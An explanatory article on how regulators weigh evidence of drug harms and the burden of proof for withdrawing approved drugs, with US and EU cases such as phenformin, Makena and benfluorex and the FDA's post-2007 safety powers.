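### From one patient to everyone

In 2023, the FDA began investigating GLP-1 receptor agonists, the group of drugs that includes semaglutide, after reports of suicidal thoughts among users. The FDA (2026) pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or in depression. It also used its Sentinel system to compare 2.2 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT2 inhibitor, and found no increase in intentional self-harm with the GLP-1 drugs. In January 2026, it asked the makers of three weight-loss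 drugs to remove their warnings about suicide.

This does not prove that semaglutide was harmless to the man in the case report. If it caused depression in 1 user in 5,000, there would be about 12 extra cases among the 60,338 trial patients who took a GLP-1 drug. In one set of semaglutide trials, 2.8% of patients had depressive symptoms serious enough to need evaluation. At that rate, the 12 extra cases would be undetectable among about 1,700 others.

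But the trials should make an assessor more doubtful about the single case, and the Naranjo scale doesn't account for that. It adds a point for earlier conclusive reports but subtracts nothing when a very large study finds no effect.

### Bradford Hill's considerations

To assess general causation, researchers often turn to *The Environment and disease*, a 1965 lecture by the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill. Hill proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. The thalidomide and Vioxx cases provide examples of each.

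| Consideration | Example |
|---|---|
| Strength: how large is the increase? | Five times as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen in VIGOR |
| Consistency: do different observers find it? | Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia each linked thalidomide to limb defects |
| Specificity: does one particular harm increase? | One new type of malformation rose in Hamburg while others did not |
| Timing: did exposure come first? | Affected mothers had taken thalidomide early in pregnancy |
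| Gradient: does more drug mean more harm? | Some of the highest risks with Vioxx were at doses above 25 mg |
| Plausibility: is there a mechanism? | Vioxx reduced a substance that counteracts clotting |
| Coherence: does it fit the other facts? | The United States, where thalidomide was not on sale, had no comparable epidemic |
| Experiment: does removing the cause help? | The epidemic ended after the withdrawal |
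| Analogy: does something similar do the same? | Celecoxib, a related drug, also raised heart risk in a trial |

Many textbooks present Bradford Hill's considerations for judging causality as "criteria" to tick off. Phillips and Goodman, in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, point out that Hill never used that word and denied that any fixed rules were possible. Only timing is indispensable, since a cause cannot follow its effect. A drug may be the cause even when the association is not specific, because one drug can cause several unrelated harms, or when nobody has discovered the mechanism. As of 2004, Phillips and Goodman knew of no study that had tested whether conclusions based on such lists are right more often.

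### What each kind of evidence can show

How much a study can reveal depends on how common the illness is without the drug and how much the drug increases the risk of it. Jick explained this in *Learning how to control biases in studies to identify adverse effects*, as part of work going back to 1977.

Case reports can be enough to show that a drug caused a harm that is otherwise very rare, like the limb defects from thalidomide. They are also strong evidence when the harm follows within minutes of a dose or returns each time the patient takes the drug.

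Cohort studies such as Sentinel's can detect smaller increases, but they cannot fully correct for differences between the patients who take a drug and those who do not. Alanazi and Alanazi cite a cohort of 162,253 people in which the risk of major depression was nearly three times as high among GLP-1 users as among matched non-users. The FDA's pooled trials found no such increase. People who seek treatment for obesity may differ from those who don't in ways that matching misses, and they see doctors more often, so they have more chances to be diagnosed.

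Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the drug. If they are large and long enough, they provide the best evidence that a drug moderately increases the risk of a common illness.

Regulators have often withdrawn drugs on the basis of case reports. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs that left the market in at least one country because of deaths. The evidence was case reports for 79 of them (83%) and randomised trials for eight. Onakpoya and colleagues call the evidence poor on the whole, but they accept that some of it was convincing. A trial is not needed, for example, to establish that an overdose of a sedative stops people breathing. Follow-up studies could settle whether a drug causes less obvious harms, but they are often never done. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a study of 63 suspected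 reactions that doctors described in five journals in 1997. Researchers later found supporting data from controlled studies for three of them.

### Why "not statistically significant" is not "safe"

If a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack from 0.6% to 1.2%, a trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on placebo has only about a 30% chance of producing a statistically significant result. In the other 70% or so of such trials, the manufacturer could truthfully report no significant increase. The upper end of the confidence interval shows how large an increase the trial did not rule out.

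A statistically significant result can also mislead, because the test accounts only for chance. It does not detect a biased comparison or badly recorded events, which Hill thought were often the larger problem.

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a company's argument that reports of side effects cannot matter to investors unless there are enough of them to be statistically significant. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy applied inside the nose, and investors sued because it had not disclosed reports that some users lost their sense of smell. The Court noted that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might care about it too. It did not require companies to disclose every report, because whether a report matters also depends on its source, content and context.

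The justices were deciding whether a securities lawsuit could go ahead. They did not find that Zicam destroyed the sense of smell, and they set no standard for withdrawing a drug.

### Comparing the expected losses

Hill argued at the end of his lecture that the evidence needed for action should depend on how much people would lose by it. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the fats and sugar they like. Phillips and Goodman object to the drug example because he dismissed the women's own wishes, and they note that a real morning-sickness drug, Bendectin, later left the market and was then rehabilitated. They still think the principle is right. A regulator's decision to wait can also do harm.

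Let *p* be the probability that the drug causes the harm. A regulator should act when

*p* × (loss from waiting if the drug is harmful) > (1 − *p*) × (loss from acting if it is harmless).

Suppose 100,000 people take a drug suspected of causing deaths, and a trial that would settle the question takes two years. If the suspicion is right, the drug will kill 400 of them in that time. Either way, it will prevent 100 deaths from the disease it treats.

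| Deaths over two years | Drug is harmful | Drug is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it on sale | 400 | 0 |
| Withdraw it | 100 | 100 |

Waiting leads to 300 additional deaths if the drug is harmful (400 − 100), and withdrawing it leads to 100 if it is harmless. The expected additional deaths are equal when *p*, the probability of harm, is 100/(100 + 300), or 25%. If *p* is 40%, the expected additional deaths are 120 from waiting and 60 from withdrawing, so the regulator should withdraw the drug. If *p* is 10%, the figures are 30 and 90, so it should wait.

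Now suppose another drug prevents 90 of the same 100 deaths without the suspected harm. Withdrawal then leads to only 10 additional deaths if the drug is safe, while waiting leads to 390 if it is harmful, and the threshold falls to 10/400, or 2.5%. A 10% chance that the drug is harmful is now enough to justify withdrawal. This is why pioglitazone mattered so much in the dispute over rosiglitazone, and naproxen in the one over Vioxx.

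If 5,000 of the patients cannot take the other drug, their threshold is still 25%. At a probability of 10%, the best choice is to restrict the drug to those patients.

The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate. Nobody knew *p* for rosiglitazone in 2007, and a p-value does not supply it, because a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the drug has no effect. The alternative may have undiscovered risks, especially if it is newer. Withdrawal can also end the trial that would have settled the question, so a mistake may never be discovered. The calculation still shows that no single level of certainty, such as 95%, can be right for every drug.

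Onakpoya and colleagues think regulators have often followed the precautionary principle instead, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a possibly dangerous activity. Phillips and Goodman reject a strict version of it, arguing that restricting a product until someone proves it safe is as arbitrary as leaving it unrestricted until someone proves it harmful. Yet a legal dispute needs a default, because one side has to win when the evidence is inconclusive.

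### The burden of proof in American law

Before approval, the burden of proof is on the applicant. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, the applicant must submit full reports of the studies of the drug's safety. The government can refuse approval because it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, as the appeals court noted in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*.

After a drug is approved, the government has to act first. Section 505(e) of U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the main American drug law as later amended, still contains the 1962 law's two safety grounds for withdrawing approval, that a drug is unsafe or that it is "not shown to be safe". The government must also withdraw approval if new information leaves no substantial evidence that the drug works, or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact.

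The "not shown to be safe" ground for withdrawal requires new evidence or new test methods, so officials cannot use it merely because they now judge the original file differently.

In *Hess & Clark v. FDA*, the D.C. Circuit (1974), a federal appeals court, explained how this divides the burden of proof. The case concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers implanted in cattle to fatten them, and the animal-drug law had a similar clause. The FDA had found traces of DES in meat and withdrawn approval without a hearing. The court set the withdrawal aside, finding that the agency had not adequately investigated how the residues bore on safety (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). The agency must produce new evidence and explain how it bears on safety before the manufacturer has to show that the drug is safe. The FDA held a hearing and withdrew DES again in 1979, and the same court upheld that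 decision in 1980. The FDA only had to raise serious questions about the safety of the residues, not prove that they caused cancer.

Most companies never reach a hearing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* allows the FDA to tell a company that a problem is serious enough to remove its drug from the market, and to ask the company to waive its right to a hearing. A company that agrees avoids having to defend its evidence in public.

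### Phenformin and the "imminent hazard" power

Only the cabinet secretary responsible for health can suspend a drug as an "imminent hazard" before a hearing, and the secretary cannot delegate that decision to the FDA. The government has used this power against a human drug only once, in 1977.

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes, but it could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976 the FDA's advisers unanimously recommended removing it. *Forsham v. Califano* (District Court, District of Columbia, 1977) gives the later dates. The Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned for an immediate suspension on 22 April 1977. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on 6 May and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. On 25 July the secretary, Joseph Califano, suspended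 approval and gave the companies 90 days to end general sales.

FDA staff estimated that phenformin killed 0.125 to 2 of every 1,000 users a year, or 4 to 60 people a month. Those figures imply roughly 370,000 users. Ordinary proceedings could have taken another 6 to 12 months, during which the staff expected 10 to 700 deaths.

Califano's reasoning closely resembled a comparison of expected losses. He considered how severe and how likely the harm would be during the ordinary proceedings, what patients would risk by stopping suddenly, whether they had other treatments, and whether the drug would probably lose its approval eventually. He also arranged limited distribution for the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risk.

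Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing that data available for so long could not show an emergency and that new warnings might be enough. The judge refused to block the suspension. He held that an imminent hazard did not have to be a sudden crisis, as long as serious harm was likely before the ordinary process could finish. He ruled only that Califano had a rational basis for the decision and did not decide who was right about the medicine.

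Even in this emergency, the order came three months after the petition, and another three months passed before general sales ended, a year after the advisers' vote.

### Makena

A company that contests a withdrawal can delay it much longer. The FDA approved Makena, the injection against premature birth, by a faster route called accelerated approval. One trial had found fewer early births, and the manufacturer had to run another to confirm that babies were healthier as a result. The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women and found neither effect. The law allows an expedited withdrawal in that situation, on the ground that the trial failed to confirm the benefit. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, records how the expedited process went:

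| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the manufacturer requests a hearing |
| August 2021 | The FDA grants the hearing |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place over three days |
| January 2023 | Witten, who presided, submits her report |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval |

The last five steps took 30 months, and Makena stayed on sale throughout. Disputes over documents, the wording of questions and the choice of advisers took up much of the time before the hearing.

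Covis, the manufacturer, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, many of them in Russia and Ukraine, and that Makena might still help women at high risk. It wanted to keep selling the drug to them during further research. It also warned that withdrawal would most affect minority women, who have premature births more often, and would lead patients to use less regulated versions from compounding pharmacies. The drug centre had found no benefit in any of the subgroups it examined. It added that Makena could cause blood clots and allergic reactions, and that selling an unproven drug would hinder the development of one that worked.

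The advisers voted 15 to 0 that Makena's second trial had not confirmed a benefit, 13 to 1 with one abstention that the evidence did not show the drug was effective, and 14 to 1 against leaving it on sale during another trial.

The burden of proof mattered for Makena because the FDA needed to show only that the drug's benefit remained unconfirmed. If it had needed to prove that the drug did not work, it might have lost. Several advisers said that nobody had proved Makena ineffective, and one of them, Ellenberg, summed up the evidence with "We just don't know". The FDA (2023) withdrew eight generic versions at the same time as Makena.

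### The burden of proof in the EU

Article 116 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, requires authorities to suspend, revoke or change a drug's approval if they consider that the drug is harmful, lacks efficacy, has an unfavourable benefit-risk balance, or does not have its declared composition. If they consider the benefit-risk balance unfavourable, they do not also have to find that the drug is harmful.

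The leading judgment, *Artegodan v. Commission* (2002), concerned an earlier version of this rule. In 2000 the European Commission ordered member states to withdraw several amphetamine-like appetite suppressants that had been on sale for decades. Its scientific advisers had concluded that the drugs lacked efficacy because they did not produce lasting weight loss. The manufacturers sued, and the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the decisions, mainly because the Commission had no power to make them.

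The judges also said that an applicant must show that a drug is safe and effective, but that once the drug is approved, the burden of proof is on the authority to show that the conditions for withdrawal are met. Because of the precautionary principle, the authority does not have to resolve the scientific uncertainty. Solid evidence that reasonably raises doubts about safety or efficacy is enough, but it has to be new. The Commission's advisers had mainly changed their view of how to judge a slimming drug, and the judges held that this did not justify a withdrawal.

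The Commission appealed, and in 2003 the Court of Justice upheld the result because the Commission had lacked the power to act. It did not rule on the other points, so the passage on the burden of proof has less authority than its fame suggests. The passage is nevertheless close to the American position. In both the EU and the United States, the authority must first find new evidence that casts serious doubt on the drug, and after that the remaining uncertainty counts against the manufacturer.

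### Should the officials who approved a drug judge its safety?

These standards leave much to the judgement of officials, who may have approved the drug themselves. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told a 2004 Senate hearing on Vioxx that the office that approves drugs was the greatest obstacle to acting on their harms, because withdrawing a drug meant admitting a mistake. He also accused the office of treating a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not. Onakpoya and colleagues note that some critics want an independent group to review the evidence on marketed drugs, while others would rather strengthen the FDA's own monitoring.

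The case for keeping approval and withdrawal decisions in one body is that withdrawal depends on a drug's benefits as well as its harms, and the officials who approved the drug know the evidence on its benefits best. A separate safety body might withdraw too many drugs, because it would be blamed for every harm it missed but very little for patients' loss of a useful treatment. It would also have to learn each drug's file from scratch.

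The Makena case supports both sides of the argument. The acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, stepped aside because she had been involved in the case earlier, an official from the FDA's biologics centre presided, and people outside the drug centre made the final decision. But the drug centre, which had approved Makena, also proposed withdrawing it, so approving officials do not always defend their decisions. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended a compromise in which the FDA's safety office would stay inside the drug centre but share authority with the approving office over safety decisions after a drug goes on sale.

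## What the FDA has been able to order since 2007

The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), which first appeared in 2006, examined the division of authority inside the FDA and also found that the agency had great power over a company before approving its drug and very little afterwards. The report helped persuade Congress to pass the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act in September 2007. Since then the FDA has been able to order studies, label changes and restrictions that it previously had to negotiate.

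### Bargaining before 2007

Before 2007, a company waiting for approval would do almost anything the FDA asked, because a refusal might delay its sales. Once the drug was on the market, the agency's main threat was to withdraw it, which was not very credible if patients needed it. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012), the FDA could also claim that a drug was "misbranded" if the company refused to change its label, and threaten to revoke approval on that ground. The agency needed the company's agreement for anything milder. After the February 2001 advisory meeting on Vioxx, Merck and the FDA took fourteen months to agree on a new label, and the agency could not impose its own wording.

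The FDA's power to require studies was just as doubtful. The agency argued that its right to demand "records and reports" from manufacturers also covered new research, but the industry disagreed, and several FDA commissioners admitted that the argument might fail in court. In 1979 the Senate passed a bill that would have settled the matter, but it failed in the House.

The agency therefore relied mostly on companies' promises. In 2005, 797 of the promised studies (65%) were "pending", meaning they were neither under way nor officially late. Companies also failed to submit 47% of the progress reports due that year. Former FDA leaders told the Institute's committee that persuasion and publicity had often been enough. The committee objected that this made the results depend on who was running the agency.

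### What Congress took from the report

The committee wanted the FDA to be able to attach conditions to a drug's sale at any time and enforce them with fines. The conditions could include new warnings, further trials or distribution only through specially trained doctors. The committee thought this would also make fast approval safer, because officials would no longer lose most of their leverage once they approved a drug. The Act largely followed this advice.

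The committee also wanted the labels of new drugs to carry a symbol for two years, like Britain's black triangle, to show that knowledge of their risks was incomplete. The Act went less far, only letting the FDA require some advertisements to state when the drug was approved. The agency declined to require a statement that a drug was new, fearing that consumers would read it as "new and improved".

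The committee had also proposed a review of all the data on each new drug within five years of approval. Congress asked only for a summary of the adverse reaction reports after 18 months or 10,000 users, whichever came later. It repealed that requirement in 2016, according to the notes to the U.S. Code (2020).

The Act also authorised $225 million over five years for drug safety work and required companies to register most of their trials and report the results publicly. Unpublished trials had been a serious problem with Vioxx.

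### Required studies and trials

The FDA can require a company to study a known serious risk, a signal of a serious risk, or an unexpected serious risk that existing data suggest. If the drug is already on sale, the agency must also have new safety information. That condition is easier to meet than the one for withdrawing a drug, because the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* defines new safety information to include a new analysis of old data. A meta-analysis like Nissen and Wolski's would qualify, even if every trial in it had finished years before.

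The FDA may require a study only after deciding that adverse event reports and Sentinel, its system for searching insurance records, will not be sufficient. It may require a clinical trial only after deciding that other kinds of study will not be sufficient either.

If case reports suggest that a new drug damages the liver, the FDA cannot order a study when insurance claims can show how often users go to hospital with liver failure. If the answer depends on laboratory results that the claims lack, the FDA can order the company to study medical records. If the patients who take the drug differ too much from those who do not for a fair comparison, it can order a randomised trial. These limits spare companies and patients unnecessary research. But each step requires a judgement, and the law sets no deadline for that judgement when the drug is already on sale.

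The law doesn't set a deadline for the study, but the company must submit a timetable and report regularly on the study's progress, including the number of patients enrolled in a trial. If the company misses the timetable without good cause, it violates the law, and the FDA decides what counts as good cause.

### Ordered label changes

Label changes have much firmer deadlines. The process begins when the FDA notifies the company of new information that the agency thinks belongs on the label.

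| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The company proposes a change or explains why none is needed | 30 days from the notice |
| If the FDA disagrees, the two sides discuss it | 30 days from the company's response |
| The FDA may order a change | 15 days from the end of the discussions |
| The company may appeal within the agency | 5 days from the order |
| The company submits the ordered change | 15 days from the order |

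The process takes at most 90 days without an extension or an appeal. The FDA can extend the discussions, and it can shorten any deadline to protect public health.

By 2012 the FDA had required 65 safety-related label changes, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Strengthens Monitoring of Postapproval Drug Safety*. The trade publication Pink Sheet's *FDAAA Safety Labeling Powers Are Invoked Selectively But Leave Drugmakers Little Room* reports that the FDA uses this power selectively but that it leaves companies few options. The number of orders probably understates the power's effect, since a company that expects to lose has less reason to resist a label change.

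### Restrictions on use

A risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) is a plan for managing a drug's serious risks. The FDA can require one if it decides that the drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. Some plans consist only of a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. If a drug would have to leave the market without stronger measures, the agency can limit it to certified doctors, pharmacies or hospitals, or require that a pharmacist see test results before dispensing it or that every patient be enrolled in a register. The documented blood tests for clozapine and the controlled distribution of rosiglitazone were each part of a REMS.

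The FDA needs new safety information before it can require a plan to manage the risks of a drug already on sale. The company normally has 120 days to propose the plan, and the agency has 180 days to review it, so a restriction can take ten months even if nobody disputes it. The company must then assess how well the plan works after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year. By law, the FDA must also avoid unduly burdening patients, especially those who are seriously ill or have difficulty reaching a doctor.

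### The penalties

A company that violates any of these requirements may not sell the drug. Like withdrawal, this penalty harms patients who depend on the drug.

The FDA can impose fines instead. If a company continues a violation after a written notice, it owes $250,000 for the first 30 days. The amount doubles every 30 days until it reaches $1 million per period, and the total is capped at $10 million, which a company would reach after about eleven months. In 2003, Vioxx earned that much roughly every day and a half. Fines of this size might worry a small company, but they are unlikely to sway one defending a best-selling drug.

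### What became of the published signals

The Act also requires the FDA to regularly screen its database of adverse event reports and publish a list of new potential signals every quarter. The FDA stresses that a drug's appearance on the list means only that the agency is evaluating a possible risk. The entry stays there until the evaluation ends, and the law sets no deadline for it.

Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022) followed the 603 safety signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021, the agency had resolved 413 of them (68.5%). It had resolved 372 of the 399 signals that were at least three years old but only 41 of the 204 newer ones, even though the newest had been public for about two years. The researchers relied on the FDA's own updates, so some evaluations may have ended before the agency recorded a result.

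The FDA acted on 322 (78%) of the 413 resolved signals. It changed the label in 319 cases and issued a public communication in 59, often doing both.

The researchers then searched for outside evidence on the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. The FDA had resolved 76 of these, and relevant research had been published on 57 of the 76. At least one study supported the agency's action for only 17 of the 57. Sentinel had published assessments of four signals, and none supported the FDA's action.

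These figures do not show that the other warnings were wrong. Schneider (2022) explains in *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* that the researchers did not count case reports as support, although these made up 70% of the publications and may be the only evidence available for a very rare harm. FDA staff can also see full case reports and company trial data that outsiders cannot. But a doctor who reads a new warning usually cannot find out which evidence prompted it. Joseph Ross, the senior researcher, wants the FDA to publish that evidence whenever it resolves a signal, even when it decides not to act.

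### Has the FDA acted sooner?

In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions Before and After the US Food and Drug*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues compared 560 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. They followed each drug to the end of 2024, looking for its first FDA safety communication, new or strengthened boxed warning, or withdrawal for safety reasons. At least one of these occurred for 130 of the drugs (23%).

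| | Approved before 25 March 2008 | Approved later |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 164 | 396 |
| First action within five years | 34 (20.7%) | 57 (14.4%) |
| Median time to those actions | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

The estimated time to a first action, adjusted for differences between the drugs, was 60% shorter for the later drugs (a time ratio of 0.40). The confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 1.07, so the true difference could be anything from 85% shorter to 7% longer. The result was not statistically significant, but it does not show that the Act made no difference.

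The fall in the median from 3.1 to 1.8 years is also hard to interpret, because the median excludes every drug on which the FDA did not act within five years. It would fall even if the only change were fewer actions in the fourth and fifth years. The FDA may still have become somewhat faster. In the published figures, it had acted on about 5% of the earlier drugs and at least 7% of the later ones within two years of approval. But these shares represent only about 9 and 29 drugs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

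The study's design would tend to hide any effect of the Act. The new powers applied to older drugs too, so if a drug approved in 2006 received its first boxed warning in 2010, the FDA already had those powers when it acted. The researchers also measured time from approval rather than from the first signal, so their figures include the years before anyone suspected a harm. They left out ordinary label changes, which are the most common result of a published signal and have the tightest deadlines under the Act.

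Other changes over the same years could have had an effect in either direction. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, the researchers cautioned that they had not designed the study to establish cause, but they think the deadlines for label negotiations could explain why some actions came earlier.

Among the drugs approved after October 2013, those with a required safety study had their first action in about a third of the time it took for those without one. The FDA requires studies of drugs it already has reason to worry about, so this difference does not show that the studies sped up the decisions.

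### Are the required studies finished on time?

A 2017 analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* covered studies that the FDA had required five to six years earlier. Companies had completed 54%, had not started 20%, and were late or still working on another 25%. The FDA objected to the article (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). A study that has not started is not necessarily late, since its timetable may set a later start date.

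According to RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements commitments progressing on schedule*, 1,147 of the 1,636 required studies still open in fiscal year 2024 (70%) were on schedule. The other 489 had missed a date in their original timetable. Of the studies required in fiscal 2018, companies had completed 35% about six years later, and 24% were delayed. A study that is on schedule can still take a long time if its timetable was generous. Outsiders also learn of delays slowly, because the FDA didn't announce the 2024 figures until April 2026.

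Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*, describes a study with more favourable results. It found that companies had completed 76 of 88 trials (86%) that the FDA had required or agreed with them when approving drugs between 2016 and 2023. But the sample is small compared with the 1,636 open requirements. Both totals also include studies of whether drugs work or are suitable for children, which the FDA can require under other laws. Companies had published results from 94% of the completed efficacy trials but only 75% of the safety trials.

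### Deciding still takes time

The deadlines for label changes and REMS begin only after the FDA decides it wants one. If the 2007 Act had been in force in February 2001, and the FDA had sent Merck a notice the day after the advisory meeting on Vioxx, the company would have had to submit the new label by May, eleven months before it appeared. But if the agency was still requesting analyses for most of that year, as Merck maintains, it was not ready to send a notice, and no deadline would have applied.

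A trial that the FDA orders may take years, and it may become unethical as the evidence of harm grows, as some FDA officials argued about the TIDE trial of rosiglitazone. The order may even delay a decision about the drug, because an official who expects much better evidence in four years has a reason not to act on weaker evidence now.

Disagreement inside the agency can cause further delay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that the FDA had not clearly defined the roles of the office that reviews new drugs and the office that monitors them after approval. In *Drug Safety* (2009), GAO concluded that the FDA had begun to improve its oversight but had more to do. The Act requires the agency to consult both offices about a REMS, but this does not resolve disagreements between them.

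Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to help fund the FDA's reviews of new drugs, and the agency has agreed to time limits for those reviews. The Act sets no comparable limit for evaluating safety signals. The Institute of Medicine suggested that timely safety reviews after approval could become one of the goals tied to the fees. That would give managers a reason to assign more staff to this work. It could also repeat a problem the Institute's committee had heard about in the approval process, where deadline pressure made it hard for reviewers to pursue their safety concerns.

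## How the EU's pharmacovigilance committee decides

The EU divides drug approval and safety monitoring between two committees of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) judges applications for new drugs. The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which began work in July 2012, assesses safety signals and recommends what to do about them. The division is incomplete because the CHMP, among other bodies, can change the PRAC's recommendations.

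### Why the EU created the PRAC

Before 2012, EMA had only a working party on drug safety, which advised the CHMP. Most older drugs had national approvals, so one country could restrict a drug while its neighbours did not. In December 2008 the European Commission proposed a reform, citing an estimate that adverse reactions killed 197,000 people a year in the EU. The EU adopted the law in December 2010.

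The Commission proposed the PRAC a year before benfluorex, a drug sold as Mediator, left the French market. The French scandal over benfluorex, which many people associate with the PRAC, led instead to a second set of changes in October 2012.

### Benfluorex in France

The French company Servier sold benfluorex from 1976 for people with high blood fats and for overweight people with diabetes. Many doctors prescribed it for weight loss. The body turns both benfluorex and the appetite suppressant fenfluramine into norfenfluramine.

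| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1995 | France restricts fenfluramine and similar drugs over a link with high blood pressure in the lungs, but not benfluorex |
| 1997 | Fenfluramine leaves the market after American doctors link it to damaged heart valves |
| 1998 | Doctors at the French health insurer warn the drug agency that people are using benfluorex to lose weight |
| 1999 | A cardiologist in Marseille reports a patient with valve damage |
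| 2003 | Spanish doctors publish another case, and Servier stops selling the drug in Spain |
| 2007 | The French agency ends its use for blood fats but leaves it on sale for diabetes |
| November 2009 | The agency suspends it |

Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, forced the final decision by collecting cases and comparing them with other patients. Researchers at the health insurer then searched the records of about a million people with diabetes. Those who had taken benfluorex were about three times as likely to be hospitalized with leaking heart valves. Estimates of deaths from the drug in France range from about 500 to 2,000.

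French government inspectors concluded in 2011 that the agency could have withdrawn benfluorex in 1999. There was only one report of valve damage at the time, but the case for acting was strong because benfluorex produced the same substance in the body as a drug that had just been withdrawn for causing such damage.

In March 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter and fined it €2.7 million. It also fined the drug agency €303,000 for acting too slowly. In December 2023 an appeal court added a conviction for fraud, raised the company's fine to more than €9 million and ordered it to repay about €415 million to health insurers. Servier, which said it had not known of a serious risk before 2009, announced a further appeal.

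The 2012 amendments require a company that stops selling a drug to give regulators its reasons, and a country considering a withdrawal on safety grounds to start an EU-wide review. Under these rules, Servier would have had to explain why it stopped selling its drug in Spain. But regulators still depend on the company's honesty, and companies gave "commercial reasons" for nearly all the recent EU withdrawals that Bouwman and colleagues counted.

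### Members and deadlines

According to EMA's *PRAC members*, each EU country and each other country in the European Economic Area appoints one member and an alternate. The Commission appoints six independent scientific experts and one representative each for patients and health professionals. The members elect the chair. Most of the national members work for agencies that also approve drugs, so the committee is less independent of the approval system than its name suggests.

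EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) describes how a signal reaches the committee. Whoever finds it, whether EMA, a national regulator or a company, first validates it by checking that the evidence is new and strong enough to justify more work. For a drug with EU-wide approval, the committee member responsible for that drug then confirms or rejects the signal. For nationally approved drugs, a lead country usually does this. The committee discusses every confirmed signal, decides how urgent it is and appoints a member to lead the assessment.

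| Step | Usual time limit |
|---|---|
| Confirming a validated signal | 30 days |
| Manufacturer's reply to a request for data | 2 months |
| Committee's assessment of the reply | 60 days |

The committee can shorten or lengthen the last two limits. It usually sends its questions to the company that developed the drug rather than to makers of generic copies, because the developer should have the most data. It then recommends an action, from routine monitoring to a referral.

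When the PRAC requests data, companies must answer, and no other body has to approve the request. A label change for a drug with EU-wide approval needs the CHMP's endorsement. If the drug has only national approvals, the PRAC merely informs the CMDh, a group of national regulators, before the companies make the change.

### Referrals

A referral is a formal review of whether a drug, or a whole group of drugs, should stay on the market and on what terms. EU law provides three main routes:

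| Route | Used for | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 107i, the urgent procedure | Safety concerns that may justify suspension or withdrawal | A member state or the Commission |
| Article 31 | Questions of EU-wide importance, mostly about nationally approved drugs | A member state, the Commission or the manufacturer |
| Article 20 | Drugs with EU-wide approval | The Commission, on its own initiative or after a member state raises a concern |

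Under the urgent procedure, the PRAC has 60 days to make a recommendation. If the review includes a drug with EU-wide approval, the recommendation goes to the CHMP, which has 30 days to adopt an opinion, and the Commission then issues a binding decision. If all the drugs have national approvals, it goes to the CMDh, which also has 30 days. When the CMDh's members all agree, their countries carry out the decision directly. When only a majority agrees, the Commission decides. The CHMP and the CMDh may depart from the PRAC's recommendation but must explain their scientific reasons.

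*Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority* says that the Commission "mostly rubberstamps" EMA's opinions, because the member states have already settled their scientific differences in the committees. Suspensions can still meet resistance, as happened with hydroxyethyl starch.

In urgent cases, the committee can act before a referral ends. In 2025 it examined reports of older people hospitalised after receiving a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease. The Commission started a referral, and in May the committee told doctors not to give the vaccine to anyone aged 65 or over during the review. The committee lifted that restriction in July.

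### What happens to the signals

Potts, Genov and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Safety of Medicines in the European Union*, studied the system from September 2012 to June 2018. EMA and the national regulators reviewed more than 26,000 potential signals, validated 563 and confirmed 465. Of the 453 the committee assessed, 50.3% led to a recommendation to change the label, 34% to routine monitoring and 3.8% to a referral.

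The median time from confirming a signal to making a recommendation was five months. The fastest recommendation took five days, after a study in Botswana suggested that the HIV drug dolutegravir might cause malformations of the brain and spine in babies. Later data largely removed the concern. Another signal, about anxiety and panic attacks with a hormonal coil, began with a petition from a German patients' organisation. It took nine months and ended in routine monitoring.

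Potts and colleagues call the system responsive, but two of them have chaired the committee and others worked for EMA. Their five-month figure also leaves out the time needed to find, validate and confirm a signal, and the time companies need to change their labels afterwards. It therefore cannot be compared with the years that many signals spend on the FDA's quarterly list. The FDA lists potential signals at an early stage, whereas EMA validated only 2.1% of the ones it reviewed and so removed most weak leads before the five months began.

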